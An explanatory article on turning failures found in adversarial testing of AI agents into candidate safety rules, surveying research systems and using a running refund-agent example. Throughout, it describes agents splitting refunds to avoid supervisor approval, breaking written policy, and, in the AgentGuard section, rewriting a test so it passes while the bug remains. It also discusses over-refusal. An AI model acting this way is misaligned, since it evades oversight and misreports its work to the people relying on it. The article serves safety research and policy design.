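# Generating candidate safety rules from failures found in adversarial testing

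## What a safety rule is and how a test exposes a gap

A safety rule states what an AI system must, may or must not do. "Do not give out a customer's address" is a rule, and so is a line of code that stops any bank transfer above a set amount. The rules in force for a system make up its policy. Policy writers cannot foresee every request, so developers look for missing cases through adversarial testing, in which they put the system in situations designed to make it misbehave and record what happens. Sometimes a test exposes a gap, which is a case the policy does not cover or handles incorrectly. Someone then has to write a new rule or amend an old one. Researchers and companies now use software to draft candidate rules from these failures for people to approve or reject.

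Much of this work concerns agents, which are language models (programs trained on text to produce text) with tools that let them act, such as a payment system. Suppose an online shop's support agent may refund up to $200 without approval and must ask a supervisor for anything more. In a test, someone playing a customer demands $500 back on one order and refuses to wait. The agent pays $200, then another $200, then $100. Each payment is within the limit, but the customer has received $500 without a supervisor looking at the order.

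### Where a rule can act

The shop's rule could act through the model's training, through its instructions, or through a separate program that checks what the model does.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a policy written as plain-language principles. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic grants that clear rules are transparent, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate, but adds that they "often fail to anticipate every situation". According to its announcement, the company therefore keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes behaviours and otherwise relies on principles broad enough to carry over to new situations. Training is a slow way to correct a refund limit, though. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that safety behaviour trained into a model is expensive to update and offers no further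 protection once an attacker has got round it.

Instructions are much easier to change. The developer writes the policy into the system prompt, a text that the model receives before every conversation. OpenAI assigns an authority level to each instruction and to each policy in its Model Spec, the rulebook for its models. When two conflict, it tells the model to follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. The spirit of the shop's rule plainly forbids splitting a refund, and a capable model might well act on it. But compliance now depends on the model's reasoning, which can be poor. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a 26-billion-parameter open model the written policy of a simulated airline and had it serve simulated customers. Of the 353 tool calls that changed a booking or another record, 234 (66.3%) broke the policy. Under a more lenient reading of the clause about customers confirming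 changes, the share was 36.8%. The leading commercial models are far larger and probably do better. The policy already covered the cases in which the model broke it, so no new rule would have prevented these failures.

Enforcement did help. When Yu and colleagues put a program between the agent and its tools to check every call against rules compiled from the same policy, violations fell to 3 in 116 calls. Such a program is a guardrail, a component outside the model that checks inputs, outputs or actions against rules. Many guardrails check only text, which suits rules about what a system may say. In the shop's case, a text filter would find nothing wrong with "Your refund is on its way", because the damage is in the payments. A guardrail on actions checks the payments themselves. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a commercial version from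 Amazon's cloud business, in which a gateway intercepts each request from agent to tool and allows or denies it, and compliance staff can change the rules without changing the agent's code.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) argues for strict checks on tool calls because a guardrail that is itself a language model cannot guarantee compliance. That is right, but a strict check guarantees compliance only with the rule as written, and the shop's rule let the $500 through.

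### One rule in three forms

In plain language, the shop's rule is "Refunds above $200 need a supervisor's approval." *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) notes that most policy guidance on AI starts out as prose, which practitioners have to convert before a program can enforce it. A sensible reader takes "refunds" to mean everything the customer gets back, but the wording also allows someone to apply the limit to each payment separately. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a guide to turning such sentences into code, points out that "No more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by one caller or three against one account. Some requirements exist only as prose. An instruction to act in the customer's best financial interest sets no condition on any action, and AWS advises developers to put it in the agent's instructions, evaluations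 and training.

Written as a logical condition, the rule might be `permit issue_refund when amount <= 200`. A program can evaluate this instantly and will always return the same answer, but it can use only the facts available to it, here the amount of the current payment. Small errors in translating a rule into code also matter. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* pairs a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less" with code in Cedar, AWS's policy language, that tests for an amount *below* 500. The test therefore excludes a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows.

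When a rule's condition is met, the system can do something other than refuse. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives a rule for a personal assistant with access to a bank account: the trigger is a transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation. The rule is very short, and the hard part is writing the function that decides who counts as family.

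The crudest form is a text pattern, a rule that looks for certain characters. *AutoSpec* (2026) gives the standard example of blocking any command that contains `rm -rf /`, an instruction to delete everything on a computer. Patterns are easy to write and inspect, but they check wording rather than effect. A different command with the same result gets through, while a harmless file that quotes the forbidden string may be blocked. The shop could hold back any message containing the word "refund" and an amount above $200. This rule would catch "I have issued your refund of $500", but it would also catch the agent correctly telling a customer that a $500 refund needs approval, and it would miss three messages about smaller sums.

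### From a scenario to a candidate rule

A scenario is one test situation, with a starting state, a request and a way to judge the result. For the shop, the starting state is a $500 order with no refunds and no approval, the request is the customer's demand, and the judge is a short program that checks the payment ledger afterwards. If the agent has paid out more than $200 without approval, it has failed, regardless of its explanation. The benchmarks that Yu and colleagues used work similarly. τ²-bench, the source of the airline example, compares the final state of the simulated records with the correct one. AgentDojo combines ordinary user tasks with malicious instructions planted by an attacker, and checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

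Testers used to write such cases by hand. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the job for a chatbot in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. The classifier flagged 18,444 answers to half a million questions, a rate of 3.7%. Because it makes mistakes, a flagged answer is only a candidate failure until someone confirms it. Many failures can also come from the same gap. When the researchers trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive answers as often as possible, it succeeded over 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", mostly variations on what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Those questions form a scenario family, a set of cases that share one underlying weakness and differ in wording or detail.

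To find the weakness, people need the trace, which is the recorded sequence of inputs, actions and results in one run. Wang and colleagues write it as a chain of states *s* and actions *a*:

τ = ⟨ s₀ –a₀→ s₁ –a₁→ … –aₙ₋₁→ sₙ ⟩

In the shop's test, s₀ is an order with nothing refunded. The three actions, a₀, a₁ and a₂, are payments of $200, $200 and $100, which bring the running total from $0 to $200, $400 and $500. Each payment on its own satisfies a condition on single payments. The problem first appears at s₂, when the total reaches $400. The gap in the policy is that no rule covers totals.

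One narrow candidate rule forbids three refunds in a row. It is easy to enforce, but in the failed test it would block only the third payment, after $400 had already gone. A tester could also get around it by asking for two payments of $200. Fitting a rule to details of the known scenarios in this way is called overfitting.

A more general candidate is that everything refunded on one order, in any form, on any day and to any account, counts towards the $200 limit. This rule stops the second payment and also covers store credit, a second bank card and a customer who comes back tomorrow, but it is harder to enforce. Standard Cedar rules can check only the current request, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. AWS's newer language, Dogwood, can count and add up earlier actions, but only within one session and over at most 24 hours. The calling software supplies the session's identifier, and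 a new session starts again from zero. Dogwood therefore cannot enforce the "on any day" part of the rule. The shop would have to keep the total in its own order records and have the refund tool check it.

Even a running total can fail if payments overlap. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive at the same moment under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while one that adds up requests denies the last. An agent that sends its three refunds at once would get past the first rule in the same way.

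### Two kinds of error

A rule can block a safe case (a false positive) or let an unsafe one through (a false negative). Each invented case below involves one order without a supervisor's approval. A case is unsafe if the refunds total more than $200, and it counts as blocked if the narrow rule stops at least one payment in it.

| Refunds on the order | Total | Case is | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
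| $200, $200, $100 in one conversation | $500 | unsafe | blocks |
| $90, $90, $90 in one conversation | $270 | unsafe | blocks |
| $200, $200 in one conversation | $400 | unsafe | allows |
| $150 today, $150 tomorrow | $300 | unsafe | allows |
| $200 to a card, $100 in store credit | $300 | unsafe | allows |
| $20, $20, $20 for three chipped cups | $60 | safe | blocks |
| $50, $60 in one conversation | $110 | safe | allows |
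| $120 | $120 | safe | allows |

Precision is the share of blocked cases that were unsafe. The rule blocked three cases and two were unsafe, so its precision is 2/3, or 67%. Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the rule blocked. It blocked two out of five, so its recall is 40%. Counting by case overstates how well the rule works, because the first row counts as a success even though $400 was lost. The general rule would get all eight cases right, but this isn't evidence for it, because the table uses that same rule to define "unsafe".

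In real tests, too, rules can make one kind of error much more often than the other. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for household robots, which achieved a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Few of the blocked cases were safe, but the rules missed nearly three in ten dangerous cases. The same guardrail can block too little or too much, depending on the threat. Ming and colleagues found that one from the security company Sangfor caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling. On requests framed as role-play, it caught 97% of the harmful ones but wrongly blocked 67% of the harmless ones.

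### The steps, and why people automate them

The way from a failed test to an approved rule runs roughly as follows.

1. Run the scenarios and keep the trace of every failure.
2. Find out whether the policy has a gap or the system broke a rule it already had.
3. Draft a candidate rule, in plain language or code.
4. Test it on scenarios that its author, human or software, has not seen.
5. Measure how much legitimate use it blocks, and whether it conflicts with other rules.
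6. Have a person approve, change or reject it, and withdraw it later if it does harm.

Systems differ in how much of this they automate. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model proposes rules based on observed failures, records of harmless tasks and descriptions of the tools. Every proposed rule then goes through a formal check and an administrator's review before deployment.

The usual argument for automation is that people cannot keep up. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, say that hand-coded rules do not scale to the breadth of real policies. Ming and colleagues, several of whom work at Sangfor, describe the company's manual cycle, in which a security team discovered an attack, analysts triaged it, annotators labelled fresh examples, and engineers retrained and redeployed the guardrail. Each threat took from a few days to a couple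 of weeks, including 40 to 90 hours of annotation, retraining and checking, and the team could handle three or four new scenarios a month. These figures are one company's account of its own process, in a paper that presents SESG, the automated system that replaced it. Because the guardrail was a trained classifier, much of the time went on labelling and retraining, which a team that edits written rules would not need to do.

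## Finding out what a failed test shows

The shop's agent paid out $500 without approval. The fault may lie in the policy, the agent, the guardrail or the test itself. Each needs a different fix, so a failed test alone does not show that a new rule is needed.

| Cause | How it might look at the shop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No rule covers the case | The policy limits refunds but never mentions store credit, and the agent gives $500 in credit | Write a rule |
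| A rule is ambiguous or conflicts with another | "Up to $200" could mean per payment or per order | Reword the rule, or state which rule wins |
| The system broke a clear rule | The policy says "$200 per order" and the agent pays $500 anyway | Retrain the model, improve its instructions or enforce the rule with a guardrail |
| The guardrail could not see the relevant fact | The guardrail receives the amount of each payment but no running total | Give the guardrail that fact |
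| The test or its label (the verdict recorded as correct) is wrong | A supervisor had approved the $500, but the test ignores approvals | Correct the test |

If the shop meant its limit as $200 per order, the rule was ambiguous and needs the words "per order" added. If it meant $200 per payment, the agent did nothing wrong and the label is mistaken, although the shop may well want a stricter policy after $500 was paid out. The trace records only what the agent did, so someone at the shop has to say which limit was intended.

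Rewording the rule would not be enough either, because the guardrail would still see only the current payment. The shop has to fix both the rule and what the guardrail can see. Models can lack facts too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. When a customer comes back in a new conversation, an agent that cannot look up earlier refunds can try to follow "$200 per order" and still overpay.

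### Checking the test first

It makes sense to check the test first, because a rule written to satisfy a wrong label makes the policy worse. Wrong labels are not rare, even in τ-bench, the widely used family of benchmarks that Yu and colleagues' simulated airline is based on. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) sorts the flawed airline tasks into policy inconsistencies, ambiguous instructions, and database or grading errors. In several of them, the expected answer breaks the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a booking that meets none of the conditions for cancellation.

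Correcting the test can also hide a problem in the policy. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven airline tasks, out of 50, with no uniquely correct answer because of loopholes or conflicts in the policy. A later release of the benchmark changed 29 of the 50 tasks, including all seven. Two of these depend on the same clause. The new release permits a workaround in one and requires the agent to refuse it in the other. It resolves each case through the instructions to the simulated customer. The clause did not change, so the next task that depends on it will have the same problem.

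Where a label contradicts the written policy, *PolicyBank* (2026) assumes that the label reflects what the airline really wants and that the policy needs an update. This is useful for building test cases for policy repair, but in a real company a mismatch shows only that the label and the policy cannot both be right.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a routine check on OpenAI's tests of its own models. Each test prompt comes with a rubric, a short note on what counts as compliance. People label some invented responses as compliant or not, and an automated grader judges the same responses using the rubric. Reviewers then look into every mismatch to find out whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong. The shop could run a similar check by giving its judging program a few invented ledgers with known verdicts, including one with an approved $500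 refund.

A test's scoring method can also mislead. According to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), scoring by outcome and scoring by behaviour give different results on tasks where the agent should refuse. For example, a judge that checks only the shop's ledger would pass an agent that crashed before it could pay anyone. The permitted answers can affect results too. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues compared the values that 24 models endorse in the abstract with the choices they make in dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the abstract questions also allowed "equal preference" or "depends". When the dilemmas allowed these answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

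### Disagreement as a sign of an unclear rule

If the test was valid, someone has to check whether the rule was clear. One way is to give several models the same case and see whether they act alike. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*.

The researchers started from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had shown in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had language models write requests that put the two values in conflict. In one, a user who is about to meet the board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will save 50% on IT costs. In other versions of each request, the user strongly favoured one value, which made a neutral answer harder to give. This produced over 410,000 usable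 scenarios, and the main analysis covers a more varied subset of over 300,000.

Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. To score the answers, the researchers had Claude 4 Opus write a scale for each request and each of its two values, running from 0 for an answer that strongly opposes the value to 6 for one that strongly favours it. The same model then matched every real answer to a point on the scale. Disagreement on a request *x* among a set of models *M* is the larger of two standard deviations:

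D(x, M) = max { STD(scores for value 1), STD(scores for value 2) }

The researchers set the threshold for high disagreement at a standard deviation of 1.5, which is the result if six models score 5 on a value and six score 2. To reach that threshold, at least two models must be three or more points apart. Over 220,000 scenarios produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and over 70,000 produced disagreement among most of the twelve.

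To test whether disagreement among models was related to the rules, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed specification then public. Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. An answer failed if a majority of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed in 1.1% of 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios, and in 5.1% of 1,000 scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, which is 4.6 times as often. The rate was 9.7% in the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7% in those with the least, a ratio of more than 13. The paper's headline claim that violations were 5 to 13 times as frequent where models disagreed most is based on these two comparisons.

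Disagreement between the models can point to a problem in the rules because OpenAI trains all five to follow the same document. Training pushes them towards the same answer when the document is clear about a case, but other influences lead them to different answers when it doesn't cover the case or contradicts itself. If the rule is clear and the answers vary widely, at least one should comply, so when all five fail in different ways, perhaps no answer could have complied. The researchers found cases like this among requests for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. Refusing broke the principle "assume best intentions", and answering broke the safety rules.

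Even in the scenarios with the most disagreement, at least one model passed about 90% of the time. People can use disagreement to decide where to look, but they still have to read the rule. The judges also agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers, while o3 flagged 35.5%. Because "ambiguous" counted as a failure, some reported violations may reflect a judge's uncertainty more than a model's misconduct.

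The judges' disagreements were still useful. In one case, a model had explained in general terms how a bank might assess loan risk. o3 criticized the answer for not warning that it did not come from a licensed adviser, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it as educational. Adding a sentence to the Model Spec on when such a warning is necessary could settle this.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, although under the Model Spec they should present perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion. One of its examples is a request for a tobacco company's business plan, which the model should write without moralising. Someone who thinks the refusals were right can still conclude that they do not match the text, and a search for disagreement would have missed this. Models from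 different companies are trained on much of the same text and can share a misreading. Five agents at the shop might all read "up to $200" as a limit on each payment, and the shop would lose $500 every time despite their agreement.

### Searching the text for conflicts

Disagreement can also have causes outside the rules. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, note that nobody outside OpenAI knows which version of the Model Spec a given model learned from, and that models differ in training and ability. Their system, VeriSpec, therefore ignores behaviour and examines the text. It looks for two rules that can apply at once and that no response can satisfy together:

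∃s: Pᵢ(s) ∧ Pⱼ(s) ∧ UNSAT(Qᵢ(s), Qⱼ(s))

Here *s* is a situation, *P* is the condition under which a rule applies, and *Q* is what the rule requires. UNSAT means no response meets both requirements, even after allowing for any exceptions, examples or guidance in the surrounding text.

VeriSpec split the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules and kept them in plain language, because translating them into formal logic tends to lose the difference between "should", "may" and "must". Comparing every pair of rules would take over 80,000 checks, nearly all of them pointless, so the system sorted the rules by topic and authority level into 32 groups of 5 to 26. It compared rules only within the same authority level, since higher levels already override lower ones under the Model Spec. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then examined each group five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe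 a concrete situation, argue that no response could satisfy both rules, and explain why nothing in the surrounding text resolved the conflict.

In one confirmed conflict, a developer wants the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" translated for automatic processing, with nothing but the translation in the output. One rule requires the model to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. In another conflict, local laws require a model to leave something out and forbid it to mention the omission, but the Model Spec requires the model to tell the user.

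VeriSpec reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them (38.5% precision). The other eight were false alarms, few enough for people to read through. The whole run cost $55.62, or $11.12 per confirmed conflict. Without the demand for evidence, the same model reported 221 conflicts in the same groups of rules, of which three were real. When it was given the whole document and simply asked to find inconsistencies, it reported 16, and all were wrong, often because it had overlooked a nearby exception.

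Recall is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the conflicts in the Model Spec. The number of candidates levelled off at the fifth run, but that was the last run. Xie and colleagues sent the five conflicts to OpenAI, which responded positively and began internal discussions.

At the shop, this method could find a conflict between the refund limit and a rule such as "Refund faulty goods in full at once", because both apply to a faulty $300 kettle. It would probably miss the ambiguity in "up to $200", because both meanings come from a single rule. To find that ambiguity, the shop could show several people or models the rule and the trace, and ask each whether the agent broke the rule.

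### Deriving tests from the policy

A safety policy can also be a source of new tests. In *Inverting the Shield*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reason that a safety policy defines exactly the line an attacker has to cross. Their system, POLARIS, translates the policy into logic and uses the result to generate requests that a model should refuse.

A language model first breaks each sentence into single prohibitions, so that "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" becomes two. It then writes each one as a formula stating which facts amount to a violation. For the shop's order limit, such a formula might be:

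∀x: Total(x) > 200 ∧ ¬Approved(x) ⇒ Violation(R)

In words, any order *x* with more than $200 in refunds and no approval violates rule *R*. POLARIS builds a graph, or network, that links the people, things and actions from all the formulas. It merges near-synonyms, such as "client" and "user", and has a language model add plausible links that the policy does not state. Random walks through the graph produce chains of these items, and some chains combine several prohibitions. Another language model turns each chain into a realistic request.

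Lu and colleagues fed it 16 usage policies from nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents. It produced 28,660 requests in just under five hours, for $70.52. Every clause was covered, but a single request was enough to count as coverage, so the clauses were not necessarily tested thoroughly. In a separate comparison, 92.9% of the requests asked for something the policy forbids, against 88.9% when a language model worked from the plain text. The logic therefore improved accuracy only a little. Its main benefit is that people can trace each failure back to the clause it concerns.

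The translation can introduce errors. A language model judged an average of 92.06% of the formulas correct, but only 77.78% of those for the Chinese rules on synthetic media. POLARIS discards formulas that are malformed or logically impossible, and the paper claims that this effectively removes the effect of the remaining errors. That claim seems too strong. If the translation changed "$200 per order" to "$200 per payment", the formula would be logically consistent but would test the wrong rule.

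These tests are good at finding clauses that a model does not follow, and situations where it fails because several prohibitions apply at once. They can also cover cases slightly outside the policy's wording. If a language model links "store credit" to "refund", POLARIS could generate a customer who asks for $500 in credit, and the result might show the shop that its refund limit doesn't mention credit.

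These tests cannot reveal a danger that the policy never names. Every formula ends in a violation of some existing rule, and the graph is built from the terms in those formulas. If the shop has no rule about customers' addresses, no formula makes it a violation to give one out. Even if the agent read an address to a stranger at the end of a generated conversation, the test would record no failure. Lu and colleagues accept that their tests can be only as good as the policy they start from. Their system also writes only single requests, so it could not produce the shop's original failure, which took three payments. To find dangers that nobody has written down, developers need other sources, such as open-ended adversarial testing, customer complaints and real incidents.

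### When the rule is clear and the system breaks it

Many failures need no change to the policy. Guo and Wolfe tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the text-only parts of the Model Spec. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the newest model they tested, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reached 87%. The prompts were simple everyday requests without tricks, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave under attack. *SpecEval* (2025) found gaps of nearly 20% in how reliably AI companies' models satisfied the companies' own published guidelines.

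OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind the latest version or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model may behave well in training for reasons that do not carry over to new cases.

Retraining can fail too if the signal that guides it is wrong. Many developers train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a second model, the reward model, learns from human preferences to score answers, and the main model learns to produce answers that score well. If the reward model gives a harmful answer a high score, training encourages the harm. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for cases in which both models fail.

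A third language model writes a harmful request disguised as a legitimate one, together with one harmful and one safe answer. The main model responds to the request, and a judge scores its response for harm. Separately, the reward model scores the two prepared answers. There are three ways to fail:

| Main model | Reward model | What ARES retrains |
|---|---|---|
| Answers safely | Scores harmful content highly | The reward model |
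| Answers harmfully | Gives the harmful answer a low score | The main model |
| Answers harmfully | Scores harmful content highly | The reward model, then the main model |

When both the main model and the reward model have failed, the order of repairs matters. If developers retrained the main model first, the faulty reward model would keep giving high scores to the behaviour they wanted to remove. Adding a sentence to the policy would not correct those scores either. At the shop, a reward model that had learned to favour quick, friendly service might score split refunds highly, however clearly the policy prohibited them. A guardrail on payments could limit the damage while developers fix the reward model.

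Liang and colleagues tried this on a small main model with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion. Before the repair, 63.5% of attack attempts exposed a weakness, and in a second round afterwards 4.3% did. The share of safe answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 75% to 95%. Retraining the main model alone raised it to 86%, although that version also had fewer examples to learn from. The full repair also raised refusals of harmless requests slightly, from 7% to 10%.

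The fall to 4.3% shows mainly that the model had learned to resist attacks from ARES. These were single text messages, so the result does not extend to agents that use tools. The remaining failures often involved complex reasoning or requests whose harmfulness people could reasonably dispute. According to the paper, training these failures away usually makes a model refuse too much. For the disputed requests, people first have to decide what the rule should be.

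## Drafting rules in plain language from failures

Suppose the shop has checked its test and confirmed that its policy misses refunds split into parts. It now needs a rule. The drafter, whether a person or a language model, has to group related failures, state the harm they share, propose a rule that prevents it, add exceptions, and fit the result into the existing policy.

Say the shop has four failed tests. In the first, the agent paid $200, $200 and $100 to a customer who threatened to leave a bad review. In the second, it paid $150 on Monday and $150 on Tuesday to a polite customer. In the third, it refunded $200 to a card and gave $100 in store credit. In the fourth, it read out another customer's address, which needs a rule of its own. In all three refund cases, the shop gave away more than $200 on one order without a supervisor looking at it. This description of the harm is a good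 guide to the rule, which should cover the order, the total and the supervisor. The rule should probably leave out threats, the number of payments and the day of the week, because they aren't part of the description.

| Draft | Effect |
|---|---|
| "If a customer demands $500 and refuses to wait, do not pay it in three parts." | Too narrow. It misses the polite customer, the store credit, and anyone who asks for $400 in two parts. |
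| "Refunds on one order, in any form and over any period, must not total more than $200 unless a supervisor has approved the total." | Covers all three failures and leaves small refunds alone. |
| "Do not give refunds that are against the shop's interests." | Too vague. Every refund costs the shop money, so a strict reader would block them all, while a lenient one might pay the $500 to keep a customer. |

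The agent could have read the vague draft and still paid out the $500 to avoid a bad review, which is also against the shop's interests. The draft is tempting because it seems to cover every failure, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

The middle draft still needs an exception. If the bank returns a $150 refund because the card has expired and the agent sends it again, the ledger shows $300 although the customer received only $150. The shop could add that returned payments do not count. It should base this exception on the bank's record, because any customer can claim that a payment never arrived.

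Then the shop has to merge the new rule with the old ones. Its original rule, that a refund above $200 needs approval, is now redundant, because any single payment above $200 also takes the total above $200. Keeping both does no harm today, but if the shop later raises the limit to $250 in only one of them, the agent will have two conflicting limits. The shop also has to check separately whether the new rule conflicts with others, such as a promise to refund faulty goods in full.

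### IterAlign: a stronger model proposes the principles

Early systems automated only part of this work. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *ITERALIGN*, wanted to replace the handwritten constitution with one that a model drafts from failures. Their loop had five steps:

1. The researchers sent a batch of attack questions to the base model, the model they wanted to improve.
2. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the answers and picked out the bad ones.
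3. GPT-4, a stronger model, read the bad answers and proposed principles to prevent them.
4. The base model revised its bad answers, taking the principles one at a time in random order.
5. The researchers fine-tuned the base model (trained it further) on the revised answers and went on to the next batch.

As the base model improved, the judge flagged fewer problems. In one run on a collection of nearly 39,000 attack transcripts, only 81 batches led to any training.

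The prompt asked GPT-4 for "very specific" principles, but the first round for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, produced broad ones. One example, that the assistant should give information that is legal, ethical and helpful, could have been written without seeing any failures. Later rounds produced narrower principles, including "Ensure accuracy in mathematical calculations", which has little to do with safety. One entry from a run on a larger Vicuna model is mostly a remark that the message under review was neutral. IterAlign has no step for merging overlapping principles, testing them one at a time or removing entries like this one.

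The trained models, especially the small ones, did better on the tests. On a benchmark where a model picks the better of two answers, Vicuna-7B's score for harmlessness rose from 79% to 93%, or eight more correct answers out of 58. The overall score of the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna rose only from 75.6% to 76.5%. Human raters found 28% of the answers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model satisfactory before the process and 56% after. The researchers did not repeat their training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a small gain is due to chance. These figures describe the models after fine-tuning and don't show whether any particular principle was good.

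Chen and colleagues also claim that Llama-2-7b reached 81.4% overall and beat Meta's chat version, which was trained on over a million human annotations and scored 78.3%. The 81.4% looks like an error, because it matches the model's score in one of the four categories, and the four categories together give an overall score of about 69%. With a different set of attack questions, the model reached 73.8%, still below Meta's version.

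Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) also draft principles from data, but for robots. Their paper, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, names IterAlign among the earlier work on discovering constitutions automatically. They put the finished rules in the model's prompt, whereas IterAlign's principles affect the model only through fine-tuning.

### AgentGuard: exceptions and merging

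*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) describes more of the drafting steps. Dai and Wang started from 642 documented failures by coding agents, which edit software projects and run commands with little supervision. The failures came from 382 tasks, and each had one faulty action already marked in the trace. Dai and Wang used 461 of the failures, from 282 tasks, to write rules and kept the other 100 tasks as a held-out set for testing only.

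AgentGuard first turns each failure into a short record of the context, the action, the outcome, the evidence in the trace and the stage of the work. In one example, a user asks for a bug fix and tells the agent not to change the tests. A test fails, and the agent rewrites the test so that it passes, while the bug remains. From this record AgentGuard drafts a rule with five fields. The refund rule fits the same form:

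| Field | Coding agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| When | The task calls for a fix to the source code, and a test exposes the bug | A customer wants money back on an order |
| Do not | Change the test to get past the failure | Pay anything that takes the order's total above $200 |
| Unless | The task explicitly asks for a correction to the test | A supervisor has approved the total |
| Instead | Fix the code and run the test again | Pass the request to a supervisor |
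| Apply at | Changing the project and checking the result | Each payment or credit |

The "Instead" field is easy to forget, but an agent given only prohibitions can end up doing nothing. AgentGuard also replaces project names, file paths and error messages with general terms, as long as this does not change when the rule applies.

AgentGuard merges two rules as duplicates only if they apply at the same stage, forbid the same action under compatible conditions and offer the same alternative. A general rule may replace a specific one only if it restricts no additional legitimate work and keeps the specific rule's exceptions. The shop's vague draft would fail this test because it covers the split refunds but could also block ordinary ones. When two rules require different responses to what looks like the same action, AgentGuard keeps them separate or makes their conditions more precise. AgentGuard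 derived 15 rules from the 461 failures in this way.

Dai and Wang call these rules guardrails, but they are instructions that the agent loads before it acts, and nothing enforces them.

In the test, each of the 100 tasks contained one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to run every task three times with the rules and three times without, 600 runs in total. With the rules, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

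These are large improvements, but at least 38% of the runs with the rules were neither abnormal nor successful, compared with at least 9% without them. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from the agent doing less, and Dai and Wang name excessive refusal as the main limitation. Human reviewers rated the runs, and someone reading a whole trace could probably tell whether the agent had loaded the rules, which may have biased the ratings. The test tasks came from the same collection as the failures, and every run used the same software project. Unseen scenario families are harder than new tasks of a familiar kind and need a separate test.

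### Robot constitutions: when amendments pile up

AgentGuard ended with far fewer rules than failures, but Google DeepMind's work on robots shows how a set of rules can grow. Sermanet and colleagues began with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a dangerous change to each scene, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image model drew it. Gemini then generated several situations for the new picture and wrote good and bad instructions for each. It also drafted rules against the bad instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

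The researchers tried three ways to turn thousands of such rules into a constitution: picking rules at random, summarising them by theme, and merging them one at a time. Merging gave the best results. It added a rule only if the constitution did not already cover it and the rule introduced no ethical conflict.

They then used a language model to amend the rules automatically. The model generates a counterexample, a situation in which the rule gives the wrong verdict, and changes the rule to deal with it. It repeats this until it finds no more counterexamples or reaches a set number of rounds. For instance, Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a robot surgeon might refuse to operate on a dying patient. The amendment allows actions that minimise harm overall. At the shop, a model might produce a case in which a court orders a $900 refund, and add an exception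 for court orders. In the next round, it might produce a case in which a customer presents a forged order, and add a clause on how to verify one.

The researchers compared 339 constitutions by how often a model following each one matched human judgments of which instructions were undesirable. The test had two modes. In normal mode, the model checked each instruction against the constitution. In adversary mode, the researchers also told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to obey its constitution strictly. Adversary mode tests how much of the result comes from the written rules rather than the model's own sense of right and wrong.

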